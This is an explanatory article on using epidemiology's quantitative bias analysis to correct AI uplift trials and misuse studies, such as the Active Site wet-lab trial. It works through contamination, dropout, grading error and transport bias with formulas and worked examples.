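# Applying quantitative bias analysis to AI uplift and misuse studies

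## Random error, systematic error and bias analysis

Quantitative bias analysis is a set of methods for estimating how much flaws in a study's design and measurements have shifted its result, and for adjusting the result accordingly. Epidemiologists developed it for research on the causes of disease. The same flaws also affect research on AI uplift, which is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone.

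Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology problems, the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval reflects only random error, the chance variation in who takes part and how they perform, so we cannot be almost certain that the true effect lies within it. The 95% level is justified only if the scoring was right, nobody in the comparison group secretly used AI, dropout did not skew the groups, and the participants resemble the people whose abilities are in question.

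Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out participants using AI outside the study's platform, although most of those doing the written tasks were hourly staff with little reason to cheat. They also acknowledge that participants knew whether they had AI, and that participants' expectations may have affected their performance. The figures 2.63 and 6.87 are not adjusted for either of these possible biases.

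### Uplift trials and misuse studies

An uplift trial compares the results of people assigned, usually at random, to work with AI (the treatment arm) or without it (the control arm). The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word suggests improvement, while a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative, and that some organisations use it only for help to people with harmful aims. A usable definition has to allow for negative uplift, because a trial can find that AI made people worse at a task.

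In an observational misuse study, researchers use existing records, such as chat logs or lists of banned accounts, to estimate how often people use AI to cause harm, or how useful it is to them when they do. The researchers don't assign participants to conditions.

Either kind of study needs an estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, including for whom and compared with what. The question "How many times more likely is a person with no laboratory training to finish this task in a week with this model than with the internet alone?" comes close to defining one, while "Does AI help novices?" is too vague.

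Take an invented trial in which 200 novices attempt a task, half of them with AI.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Internet only | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The risk ratio is the probability of success in one group divided by that in the other. If the success rates are 30% and 15%, it is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2.0. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually a disease.) The odds ratio instead divides the odds, which are successes divided by failures, giving (30/70) / (15/85) = 2.43. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common, so a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will usually overstate the effect.

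Statisticians compute the interval on the logarithmic scale, where the estimate scatters more symmetrically. The standard error of the log risk ratio, a measure of that scatter, is

√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/15 − 1/100) = 0.283.

The natural log of 2.0 is 0.693. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 3.48. If researchers repeated the trial many times and chance were the only source of error, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true risk ratio. The interval does not account for systematic error.

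### Confounding, selection bias and measurement bias

Random error scatters results around the true value. Systematic error, or bias, shifts them consistently away from it because of the study's design or conduct. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) suggests finding biases by imagining the ideal trial for the question, with an infinite and representative sample, random assignment, perfect adherence and follow-up, no missing data and no measurement error. Epidemiologists group the ways real studies fall short of this ideal into three categories.

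Confounding occurs when something influences both who uses AI and who succeeds. For example, analysts might compare fraudsters who use chatbots with those who do not, and find that the chatbot users steal more. But experienced fraudsters may have adopted chatbots sooner and would have stolen more anyway, in which case the analysts would mistake the effect of experience for an effect of the AI.

Selection bias occurs when the people in the analysis differ systematically from the people the question is about, in a way that changes the answer. A company that studies misuse through the accounts it has banned will see mostly careless offenders, because careful ones escape detection. If careful offenders also get more out of the AI, the company will underestimate how effective misuse is. Wijesuriya and colleagues also count unrepresentative participants as selection bias. When the problem is that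 the effect differs between the people or conditions studied and those of concern, a more specific name is transport bias.

Measurement bias comes from a gap between what researchers record and what is true. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is described by sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test marks positive, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it marks negative. For example, if 1,000 of a million conversations are malicious, an automated classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 900 malicious conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Treating all 10,890 flags as misuse would overstate the true count by a factor of about eleven, yet the 95% interval for random error would run only from about 10,700 to 11,100.

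*Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* (Gerdts and Ahern, 2016) examines a hospital study in East Africa that attributed 52 of 253 maternal deaths to abortion. Where the law restricts abortion, women who die of its complications are less likely to reach a hospital, which causes selection bias. Clinicians who fear legal consequences may record another cause of death, which causes measurement bias. Someone using AI for a crime has similar reasons to stay out of a company's records, or to disguise what they are doing.

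### What randomisation protects against

Random assignment prevents systematic confounding at the time of assignment, because skill, motivation, prior experience and even unmeasured traits have no influence on who enters the AI arm. In any single trial, the more able people may still land mostly in one arm by chance, but this is random error, which the confidence interval accounts for.

Not every uplift study randomizes all its participants. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned their 47 participants with science and engineering backgrounds to one condition each, but the ten without such backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Alternation has the advantage that each person serves as their own comparison, but it does not guarantee that the tasks people did with AI were as hard as those they did without it.

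Randomisation does not prevent biases that arise after participants are assigned. If struggling participants quit more often in the control arm than in the AI arm, those who remain in the two arms are no longer comparable. Contamination, the use of AI by people assigned to work without it, makes the arms more alike and usually makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Randomisation does not prevent grading error either. This error is especially harmful when it is differential, meaning that its rate depends on another variable in the analysis. For example, graders who are impressed by fluent, chatbot-like prose will pass more bad answers in the AI arm than in the control arm. Non-differential error, which occurs at the same rate in both arms, typically biases the result towards no effect, though Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, warn of several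 exceptions.

Random assignment also does not affect who volunteers. A flawless trial on undergraduates gives a valid result for those undergraduates, but that result may not hold for a determined attacker who has a year to work.

How much a flaw matters depends on the estimand. Contamination biases an estimate of AI's effect compared with the internet alone, but not an estimate of the effect of a company offering its model to people who can already get other models.

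### Why a larger sample does not help

If the true success rates in the invented trial are 30% with AI and 10% without, the true risk ratio is 3.0. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and succeeds 30% of the time, the control arm's overall success rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, and the observed risk ratio is 2.0. Here is what happens as the trial grows, if the observed rates stay at 30% and 15%.

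| Participants | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.15 to 3.48 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.68 to 2.38 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 1.89 to 2.11 |

Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a trial with a hundred times as many people has a standard error one tenth as large, but its bias is the same. The small trial's interval contains the true value of 3.0 because it is so wide. The intervals from the two larger trials exclude it, and the largest trial's estimate looks very certain despite its bias.

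Bias therefore needs more attention when an interval is narrow. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, a paper on pesticide research, rates bias analysis as most valuable for studies with narrow intervals and a limited number of likely biases. Such studies look ready to guide policy even though their intervals account only for random error.

### Quantitative bias analysis

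Researchers commonly deal with bias in a limitations paragraph, where they name the possible flaws and leave the reader to guess how much these matter. Quantitative bias analysis calculates this instead. It uses bias parameters, which are numbers that determine how strong a bias is, such as the share of the control arm that secretly used AI or the sensitivity of a grader. The study's main data cannot supply these numbers, so analysts have to get them from a validation study, earlier research or expert judgement.

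The simplest form of bias analysis uses fixed values. If a share c of controls in the invented trial used AI and succeeded as often as the AI arm did, the success rate without AI is (15% − c × 30%) / (1 − c). When c is 25%, that rate is 10% and the corrected risk ratio is 3.0. This calculation is easy to check, but it treats the 25% as known.

Reporting results for a range of values of c is more candid. The risk ratio stays at 2.0 with no contamination, but rises to 2.25 if c is 10%, to 2.67 if c is 20%, and to 6.0 if c is 40%. This grid shows how much the result depends on c, but not which values of c are likely, and it becomes unwieldy once several parameters vary together. A related approach looks for the worst case by leaving a parameter free and calculating how far it could change the result.

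The third form gives each bias parameter a probability distribution. In the Monte Carlo version, a computer draws a random value for each parameter, corrects the result with those values, adds a random draw for chance error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The simulation interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the corrected estimates. Epidemiologists call an analysis that adjusts for several systematic errors together a multiple-bias analysis.

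*Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis* (Greenland, 2014) uses the example of a study of sudden infant death, in which 173 of 775 mothers who had lost a child recalled taking antibiotics in pregnancy, compared with 134 of 797 other mothers. The odds ratio is 1.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.83. If an unmeasured confounder has multiplied the odds ratio by a factor that lies between 0.80 and 1.33 with 95% probability, a crude correction is to divide the lower limit by 1.33 and the upper limit by 0.80, which gives an interval of 0.83 to 2.29. Greenland considers this interval too wide because it combines only the extremes of bias and chance, which are as likely to offset each other as to add up.

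He instead treats the logarithm of the factor as normally distributed, with a mean of 0.031 and a variance of 0.0168. Subtracting the mean from the log odds ratio corrects the estimate. Adding the variance to the random-error variance of 0.0164 gives the total uncertainty. Converted back to an odds ratio, the interval is 0.96 to 1.97. In this example, a single confounder adds about as much uncertainty as chance does, enough to make the interval include no effect.

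Faulty recall adds far more uncertainty. When Greenland also varied the accuracy of the mothers' recall at random over 250,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected odds ratios ran from 0.37 to 3.4. Under those assumptions, we can learn rather little about antibiotics from the data.

A fully Bayesian analysis extends simulation by giving every unknown quantity, including the effect itself, a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data. It then updates all of these distributions together. The results often agree closely with those from simulation, but they can differ when some of the simulated values are incompatible with the data. In the invented trial, a contamination share above 50% would imply a negative success rate without AI, so a distribution that often produces such shares should be revised.

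The choice of these distributions is partly arbitrary. Greenland accepts this, but he points out that the conventional interval also involves a choice. Reading that interval as a statement about the true effect means assuming with complete certainty that every bias is exactly zero, a much stronger assumption than most people would defend if they saw it written down.

Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, call quantitative bias analysis essential when a report recommends action and reasonable biases could change the decision. They think it may be unnecessary when the confidence interval already includes every effect that anyone takes seriously. The wet-lab trial of 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this second case, with a risk ratio of 0.79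 and an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. It would not fit that case if someone used the upper limit as evidence against large uplift.

### From smoking to multiple-bias modelling

The best-known early bias analysis concerned cigarettes. By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. Sceptics argued that a hidden trait, perhaps genetic, might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues calculated how strong that trait would have to be to explain the difference.

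Suppose that smoking does nothing, that the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by r, and that a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have it. Smokers will then show a relative risk of

(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1)).

This fraction cannot exceed either p₁/p₀ or r. To produce a ninefold risk, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. No one had identified such a trait. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, adds that the relative risk for heavy smokers was about 60, which made a hidden trait even less plausible.

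The argument was strong because the effect was large. An observational study in which AI users succeed twice as often as others is much more vulnerable to confounding, because it is easy to think of traits, such as general technical skill, that could be a few times as common among AI users and make success a few times as likely.

Cornfield's paper is often credited as the first analysis of its kind, but Lash and colleagues give priority to Joseph Berkson, a statistician and one of the critics Cornfield and his co-authors set out to answer. For decades afterwards, most such analyses addressed one bias at a time. In *Multiple-bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, Greenland (2005) advocated modelling the major biases together, using magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia as his worked example. He argued that readers' informal judgements about bias often fail when standard errors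 are small. Lash, Fox and Fink (2009) wrote a textbook, *Applying Quantitative Bias Analysis to Epidemiologic Data*, and Fox, MacLehose and Lash (2022) wrote its second edition.

Lash and colleagues observed in 2014 that researchers had known the basic methods of quantitative bias analysis for decades but still rarely used them, even though software had removed much of the labour. Ten years later, Brown and colleagues found that investigators still quantified systematic error less often than random error.

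## Listing the biases in a study

A bias analysis can correct only for biases that the analyst has thought of. Wijesuriya and colleagues point out that researchers have plenty of guidance on the calculations but little on how to find the biases. The assumptions behind a study therefore often go unstated, and analysts correct for whichever flaws come to mind. Such a partial correction can mislead. For example, correcting an uplift trial only for contamination makes any apparent uplift look larger, even if lenient grading of the AI arm had already inflated it.

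The roadmap has three steps. First, the analyst describes the ideal trial for the question, compares the real study with it, and writes down every assumption needed to treat the two as equivalent. Second, the analyst considers how each assumption could plausibly fail. Calculation begins only in the third step, when the analyst corrects for all the biases together.

### Comparing a study with its ideal trial

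The comparison covers five parts of a trial's protocol: who is eligible, what treatments they receive, how researchers assign them, how long the follow-up lasts and what counts as the outcome. Wijesuriya and colleagues work through a study of whether breastfeeding affects a child's risk of asthma at age six. In the ideal trial, doctors would diagnose the asthma. The real study relied on parents' reports, so its analysis assumes those reports are accurate. The ideal trial would also follow a representative sample of Melbourne babies from birth, whereas the real study recruited babies at 11 to 15 months, and only from families who could read and understand English. Its analysis therefore assumes that breastfeeding has the same effect in other families.

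The roadmap is meant for observational studies, but real randomised trials also fall short of the ideal. Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin (2026), in *The Ideal Trial*, argue that researchers often overlook the resulting biases and should compare both kinds of study with an ideal trial. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives eight examples of how experiments can go wrong despite randomisation, such as when researchers exclude participants after assignment.

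Choosing the ideal trial takes judgement. Moreno-Betancur and colleagues say it should be relevant to a real decision, yet close enough to the available data that those data can inform it. They warn against simply matching the ideal trial to the data. For example, defining the population of interest as "students who volunteer for studies" removes any bias from unrepresentative volunteers, but only because it changes the question being studied.

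### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the wet-lab trial of 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol.

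All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Over eight weeks, each arm had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post. The AI arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked AI tools in the internet arm, including the AI summaries on search engines.

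Participants attempted five tasks. Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) together used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were pipetting and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which arm each came from.

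| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

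Four people with AI and five without reached the primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers had named in advance as the main one. One more success in the AI arm would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 0.99. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2.

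After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its prior distributions are right. This interval's upper limit matches that of the primary endpoint by coincidence. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI models gave a modest benefit and that an average uplift above about 2.6 is unlikely.

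The paper acknowledges that the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and never required participants to join the steps into one continuous project. It cautions that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate of risk.

### Steps 1 and 2 applied to the trial

A policymaker might want to know by what factor access to mid-2025 models, on top of the internet, changed the probability that a novice with harmful intentions could complete this workflow in eight weeks. That question is narrower than asking about the risk of an attack, but the trial can plausibly help answer it. Here is how the trial compares with an ideal one.

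| Component | Ideal trial | Active Site trial | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A representative sample of novices with harmful intentions | Paid volunteers from the Boston area, mostly students | AI changes both groups' chances by the same factor |
| Treatment | Mid-2025 models, used as skilfully as such people would use them, against the internet without AI | A changing set of models after a four-hour course, against the internet with AI blocked | The course gave realistic skill, the model changes made little difference, and no controls used AI |
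| Assignment | Random | Random, with the arms in separate rooms and participants aware of their arm | Neither the rooms nor this awareness affected success |
| Follow-up | Eight weeks, with nobody leaving | Eight weeks, with 25 people leaving early or missing too many sessions | Those 25 would not have succeeded if they had stayed |
| Outcome | Completing the whole workflow | Passing three separate tests, some with amended pass marks | Passing the tests means being able to complete the workflow |

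A causal diagram helps with the second step. It has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Under the trial's own assumptions, the main chain is

assigned arm → AI use → success → recorded success.

Ability and motivation also have an arrow to success, but none to the assigned arm, because assignment was random. The analyst then adds arrows for the plausible violations:

- Ability → AI use. Controls who were struggling may have been more tempted to use AI secretly.
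- Assigned arm → staying in the trial ← ability. Both access to AI and personal ability may influence who gives up.
- Assigned arm → expectations → success. Knowing that one has AI, or lacks it, may change how hard one tries.

An arrow directly from the assigned arm to recorded success would mean that graders favoured one arm. Blinding the graders is a good reason to leave that arrow out.

In the second of these additions, two arrows point to "staying in the trial", which makes it a collider. Restricting an analysis to people with the same value of a collider makes its causes related, even if they were otherwise unrelated. For example, if AI keeps weaker participants from giving up, those who stay in the AI arm will be less able on average than those who stay in the control arm.

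The task results are another example, because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. Fourteen people succeeded at virus production with AI and nine without, a risk ratio of 1.54. Part of this gap may come from cell culture, which 53 people passed with AI and 42 without. Among those who passed, the success rates for virus production were 14/53 = 26% with AI and 9/42 = 21% without, a ratio of 1.23. But this comparison is not randomised. If AI got some weaker participants through cell culture, those who passed with AI would be less able on average than those who passed without it, and 1.23 would understate how much AI helped with virus production itself.

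Gabriel, Ocampo and Sjölander (2025), in *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs*, use such diagrams to work out which effects a trial can still estimate when participants break the rules, know which treatment they are getting or drop out. However, the diagrams don't show how large a bias is, and Wijesuriya and colleagues note that they cannot fully represent some biases. Transport bias is one of these, so the written comparison with the ideal trial is still necessary.

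### The trial's possible biases

| Possible bias | What happened | Likely effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Four of 76 controls admitted using AI, and seven gave no answer | Too small |
| Dropout | 13 people with AI and 12 without left early or missed more than four sessions | Unclear |
| Unblinded participants | Everyone knew their arm | Unclear, but too large if controls lost heart |
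| Limited AI training | Everyone had a four-hour course | Too small for people with months of practice |
| Models changing mid-study | GPT-5 was available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five | Slightly too large for the original models, probably too small for later ones |
| Self-chosen task order | Participants decided which of the available tasks to work on | Unclear for single tasks, little for the primary endpoint |
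| Amended thresholds | Researchers lowered some pass marks before learning who was in which arm | Unclear, probably small |
| Paid students | Students stood in for malicious actors | Unclear, possibly large |

The contamination figures come from a survey that participants took when they finished or left the study. The four controls who admitted using AI said they had done so once or in at most a quarter of sessions. Hong and colleagues found that excluding them changed no conclusions. This is reassuring, but exclusion is an imperfect remedy because people who break the rules may differ from those who keep them, and some who break them may not admit it.

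Whether dropout causes bias depends on the estimand. If the question is how many people complete the workflow in eight weeks, someone who gives up has failed. But if the question is how many could complete it with an attacker's determination, we don't know what the dropouts would have achieved. None of the 25 completed all three core tasks.

Hong and colleagues also analysed only the 128 people with good attendance. In this group, 51 of 64 people with AI and 40 of 64 without it succeeded at cell culture. The risk ratio barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28, but the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, fell from 0.059 to 0.025. Only two of the 13 people excluded from the AI arm and two of the 12 excluded from the control arm had passed cell culture, so the exclusions removed mostly failures, in similar numbers from each arm. The lower p-value is therefore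 not much stronger evidence of uplift, especially since this analysis is less protected by randomisation.

Over the eight weeks, controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. Controls disappointed at not having AI might have tried less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift. However, the two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so a large effect of this kind seems unlikely. Real attackers would also know whether they had AI, so analysts may reasonably count these expectations as part of AI's effect.

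Limited skill with AI is harder to dismiss as a source of bias. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote reflections on it that were published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). He notes that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images may be useful for troubleshooting experiments. He adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both are reasons to think that trials underestimate real-world uplift, but Righetti says it is not yet known whether they do.

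One finding seems to point the other way. Participants who used AI more were not clearly better at cell culture (odds ratio for heavier use 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This does not prove that practice is useless, because the interval is wide and the study did not randomize the amount of use.

 Participants who were struggling may have turned to AI more often, which would hide a benefit.

Using students causes bias only if AI helps them by a different factor than it helps malicious actors. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on cell culture varied with experience in biology. Each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied AI's odds ratio by 0.68, with an interval of 0.34 to 1.36, so AI may or may not help the least experienced much more than others. The trial has no data on how the effect varies with motive, money or available time.

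The researchers made their largest change to a pass mark in virus production, where they cut the required yield to a fifth of the original because participants had only small amounts of starting material. They made this change after the study ended but before they knew who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen it to favour a result. It may still have changed the risk ratio, because AI's effect on reaching a low pass mark can differ from its effect on reaching a high one.

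### Checking the list against practitioners' experience

An analyst who lists biases from a single study will probably miss some. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025. They identified nine challenges from the interviews and rated how specific each one is to language models.

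They consider only one of the nine, keeping the treatment the same throughout a study, to be specific to language models. Developers can change a model, its safety filters or its tools without telling anyone. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, said the same model started refusing more requests after an update. If a change reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms can remain valid, but the study measures the effect of a changing system. The Active Site team recorded when new models arrived. Unannounced updates to existing models also belong on the list of biases.

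Four other challenges also arose in older trials, but the usual remedies work poorly in uplift trials. These are choosing a control condition when AI is part of everyday software, participants' uneven and changing skill with AI, contamination and the sharing of tips between arms, and participants' expectations. Someone in the control arm of an uplift trial can usually open a chatbot at home, whereas the control group in a drug trial, as one interviewee remarked, probably can't obtain the drug.

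The remaining four are familiar problems that language models make more frequent or severe. Researchers have to choose a few realistic tasks from many, recruit participants who resemble the people of concern, document their methods despite commercial and security restrictions, and interpret results that may not hold for later models.

This comparison reveals three more gaps in the list. First, the Active Site controls used an internet without AI summaries or chatbots, so using them as the baseline would exaggerate the uplift from releasing one more model. Second, the trial covered only one route to a harmful capability, and little uplift on that route does not rule out more on another. Third, participants may have shared tips. The team made this less likely by putting the arms in separate rooms and blocking messaging, but the effect of any difference between the rooms then cannot be separated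 from the effect of AI access.

The nine challenges are not a complete checklist either. They omit amended thresholds and dropout, although the interviewees did suggest statistical adjustments for dropout. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* gives a useful standard list from medicine. It includes performance bias, which blinding participants and staff can address; detection bias, which comes from measuring outcomes differently in each group; and attrition bias, which comes from differences between groups in who withdraws.

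The agreement between the interviews and the trial's own list of limitations is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Two of the trial's authors, Hong and Roberts-Gaal, helped write the interview study. Only 16 of the 53 invited experts took part, and just one of them worked at an AI company.

### Deciding which biases to calculate

Modelling every bias on a long list is impractical because each one needs parameters that somebody has to justify. Wijesuriya and colleagues model the most plausible violations and record the less plausible ones in a supplement, with reasons for leaving them out. Another reasonable criterion is whether a bias could change a decision.

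Suppose a policymaker wants to cite the upper limit of 2.62 as evidence against large uplift. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study to the trial, predicted that a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If five is the level of concern, the biases would have to raise the upper limit by a factor of about 1.9 to undermine the policymaker's claim.

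Contamination alone probably can't do this. The simple correction raises the upper limit to about 2.9 if the four controls who admitted using AI gained its full benefit, and to 3.6 if the seven who gave no answer did too. Those are generous assumptions, given how little AI use the four reported. Contamination is still worth including, because biases compound. Three biases that each raised the limit by a quarter would together raise it from 2.62 to 5.1. In simulations by Wijesuriya and colleagues, correcting for one bias at a time left large errors that a joint correction removed.

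Dropout is also worth quantifying. Similar numbers of participants left each arm (13 from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm), but so few people completed the core tasks that a handful of dropouts could change the result. If three of the AI-arm dropouts would have succeeded had they stayed, and none of the control dropouts would have, the risk ratio would rise from 0.79 to 1.38.

The differences between students with a four-hour course and determined attackers with months of practice could matter most. There is little data on these differences, so their parameters will depend heavily on judgement, which is a reason to use wide distributions rather than leave the differences out.

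Other biases can stay in the written list. The researchers amended the thresholds without knowing the arms, and the primary endpoint counts every participant, whatever order they chose for their tasks. Biases that exaggerate uplift cannot undermine this claim, but any large ones still belong in the calculation, since correcting only for biases in one direction would bias the result. Analysts should settle the list before they see any corrected estimates. Otherwise they could unintentionally keep the biases that lead to the answer they expected.

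## Correcting for measurement error and contamination

Similar arithmetic corrects for grading error and contamination, because each puts some people under the wrong label. A grader might pass a plan that would fail, or analysts might count someone as working without AI who used a chatbot for help. If they know how often each kind of mislabelling happens, analysts can work back from the recorded numbers to the true ones.

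Medical researchers rarely correct for measurement error. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies, of which 44% mentioned measurement error. Only 7% of those investigated it or corrected for it.

### Correcting a yes-or-no result

Suppose that participants write plans, and that a share p of the plans would really work. Graders pass working plans at a rate equal to their sensitivity (Se). They also pass faulty plans, at a rate of one minus their specificity (1 − Sp). The share of all plans that they pass, q, is therefore

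q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and so

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The subtraction removes the passes that graders would give even if no plan worked. The division then corrects for each working plan adding, on average, less than one pass to the count.

The formula can recover the true count for the misuse classifier that flagged 10,890 of a million conversations when only 1,000 were malicious. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, or 1,000 conversations. But this works only because the error rates are known exactly. When the thing being counted is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate by as much as the true count. If the analyst believed the specificity was 98.95%, the same flags would imply about 440 malicious conversations.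 At 98.9%, the estimate would be negative.

A negative estimate can mean that the assumed error rates don't fit the data, but in a small study it can also occur by chance. The formula also fails when Se + Sp = 1, because graders then pass good and bad plans at the same rate, so their verdicts contain no information about which plans are good.

Correction also makes the estimate less precise. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the divisor is 0.75, so the standard error of the corrected share is a third larger than that of the recorded share. This holds even if the analyst knows both rates exactly, and uncertainty about the rates increases the error further.

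### Equal error in both arms

If the true success rates are 30% with AI and 15% without, graders with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 in both arms will record rates of 27.5% and 16.25%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 11.25, and the risk ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.69.

False passes do all the damage to the risk ratio here. If the graders never passed a faulty plan but still missed a fifth of the working ones, they would record 24% and 12%, and the ratio would stay at 2.0. The corrected ratio depends only on the false-positive rate, f = 1 − Sp:

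risk ratio = (AI-arm share − f) / (control-arm share − f).

The false-positive rate f matters more when success is rare. In the cell culture task of the Active Site trial, 53 of 77 participants succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without. A false-positive rate of 5% would move the risk ratio only from 1.25 to 1.27. The primary endpoint, which four people reached with AI and five without, is far more sensitive to false positives. A rate of 2% would lower its risk ratio from 0.79 to 0.70, and a rate of 5% would lower it to 0.12, because almost every recorded success would then be false. Errors on this scale are unlikely, though, because participants had to pass three separate tests to reach that endpoint.

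In these examples, equal error pulls the estimate towards no effect. According to Gerlach-Wood and colleagues, the direction of the bias also depends on which variable is measured badly, whether it has more than two categories, and whether errors in different variables are correlated. For example, if an observational study adjusted for prior skill using a poor measure of it, the adjustment would remove only part of the confounding, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

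### Graders who favour fluent answers

Unequal error can make AI appear to provide uplift when it provides none. In this invented example, AI makes no difference to whether a plan would work, but graders are more likely to mistake faulty plans for workable ones when they are well written.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would really work | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
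| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Working plans passed, as a share of all plans | 16% | 16% |
| Faulty plans passed, as a share of all plans | 12% | 4% |
| Recorded success | 28% | 20% |

The recorded risk ratio is 1.4. With 500 people in each arm, its 95% confidence interval would be 1.12 to 1.75, and most readers would take the result as strong evidence that AI helped.

Using the right specificity for each arm brings both rates back to 20%. But an analyst who assumed the graders were equally strict with both arms and used 0.95 for each would get 30.7% with AI and 20% without, a risk ratio of 1.53, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Corrections should therefore not assume equal error by default when the graders can see how something is written.

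The false uplift also grows as real success becomes rarer, because graders have more faulty plans to pass by mistake. If only 5% of plans in each arm would work, the same graders would record success rates of 18.25% and 8.75%, a risk ratio of 2.1. Grading errors can also hide success in the AI arm. Suppose 20% of plans in each arm would work, but graders distrust polished prose and pass only 60% of the working plans in the AI arm, at a specificity of 0.95. They would record 16% against 20%, and a tool with no effect would appear to reduce success.

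Much of the public evidence on biological uplift is open to this problem. Hong and colleagues point out that earlier public studies with human participants mostly used text-based planning and information retrieval, citing a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, a 2024 red-team exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the research organisation RAND, and a 2024 study by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Graders of such written work still see the prose, even when the participant's name and arm are hidden. The email security company Barracuda reported in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that AI-written malicious emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. A grader could pick up on the same signs without meaning to.

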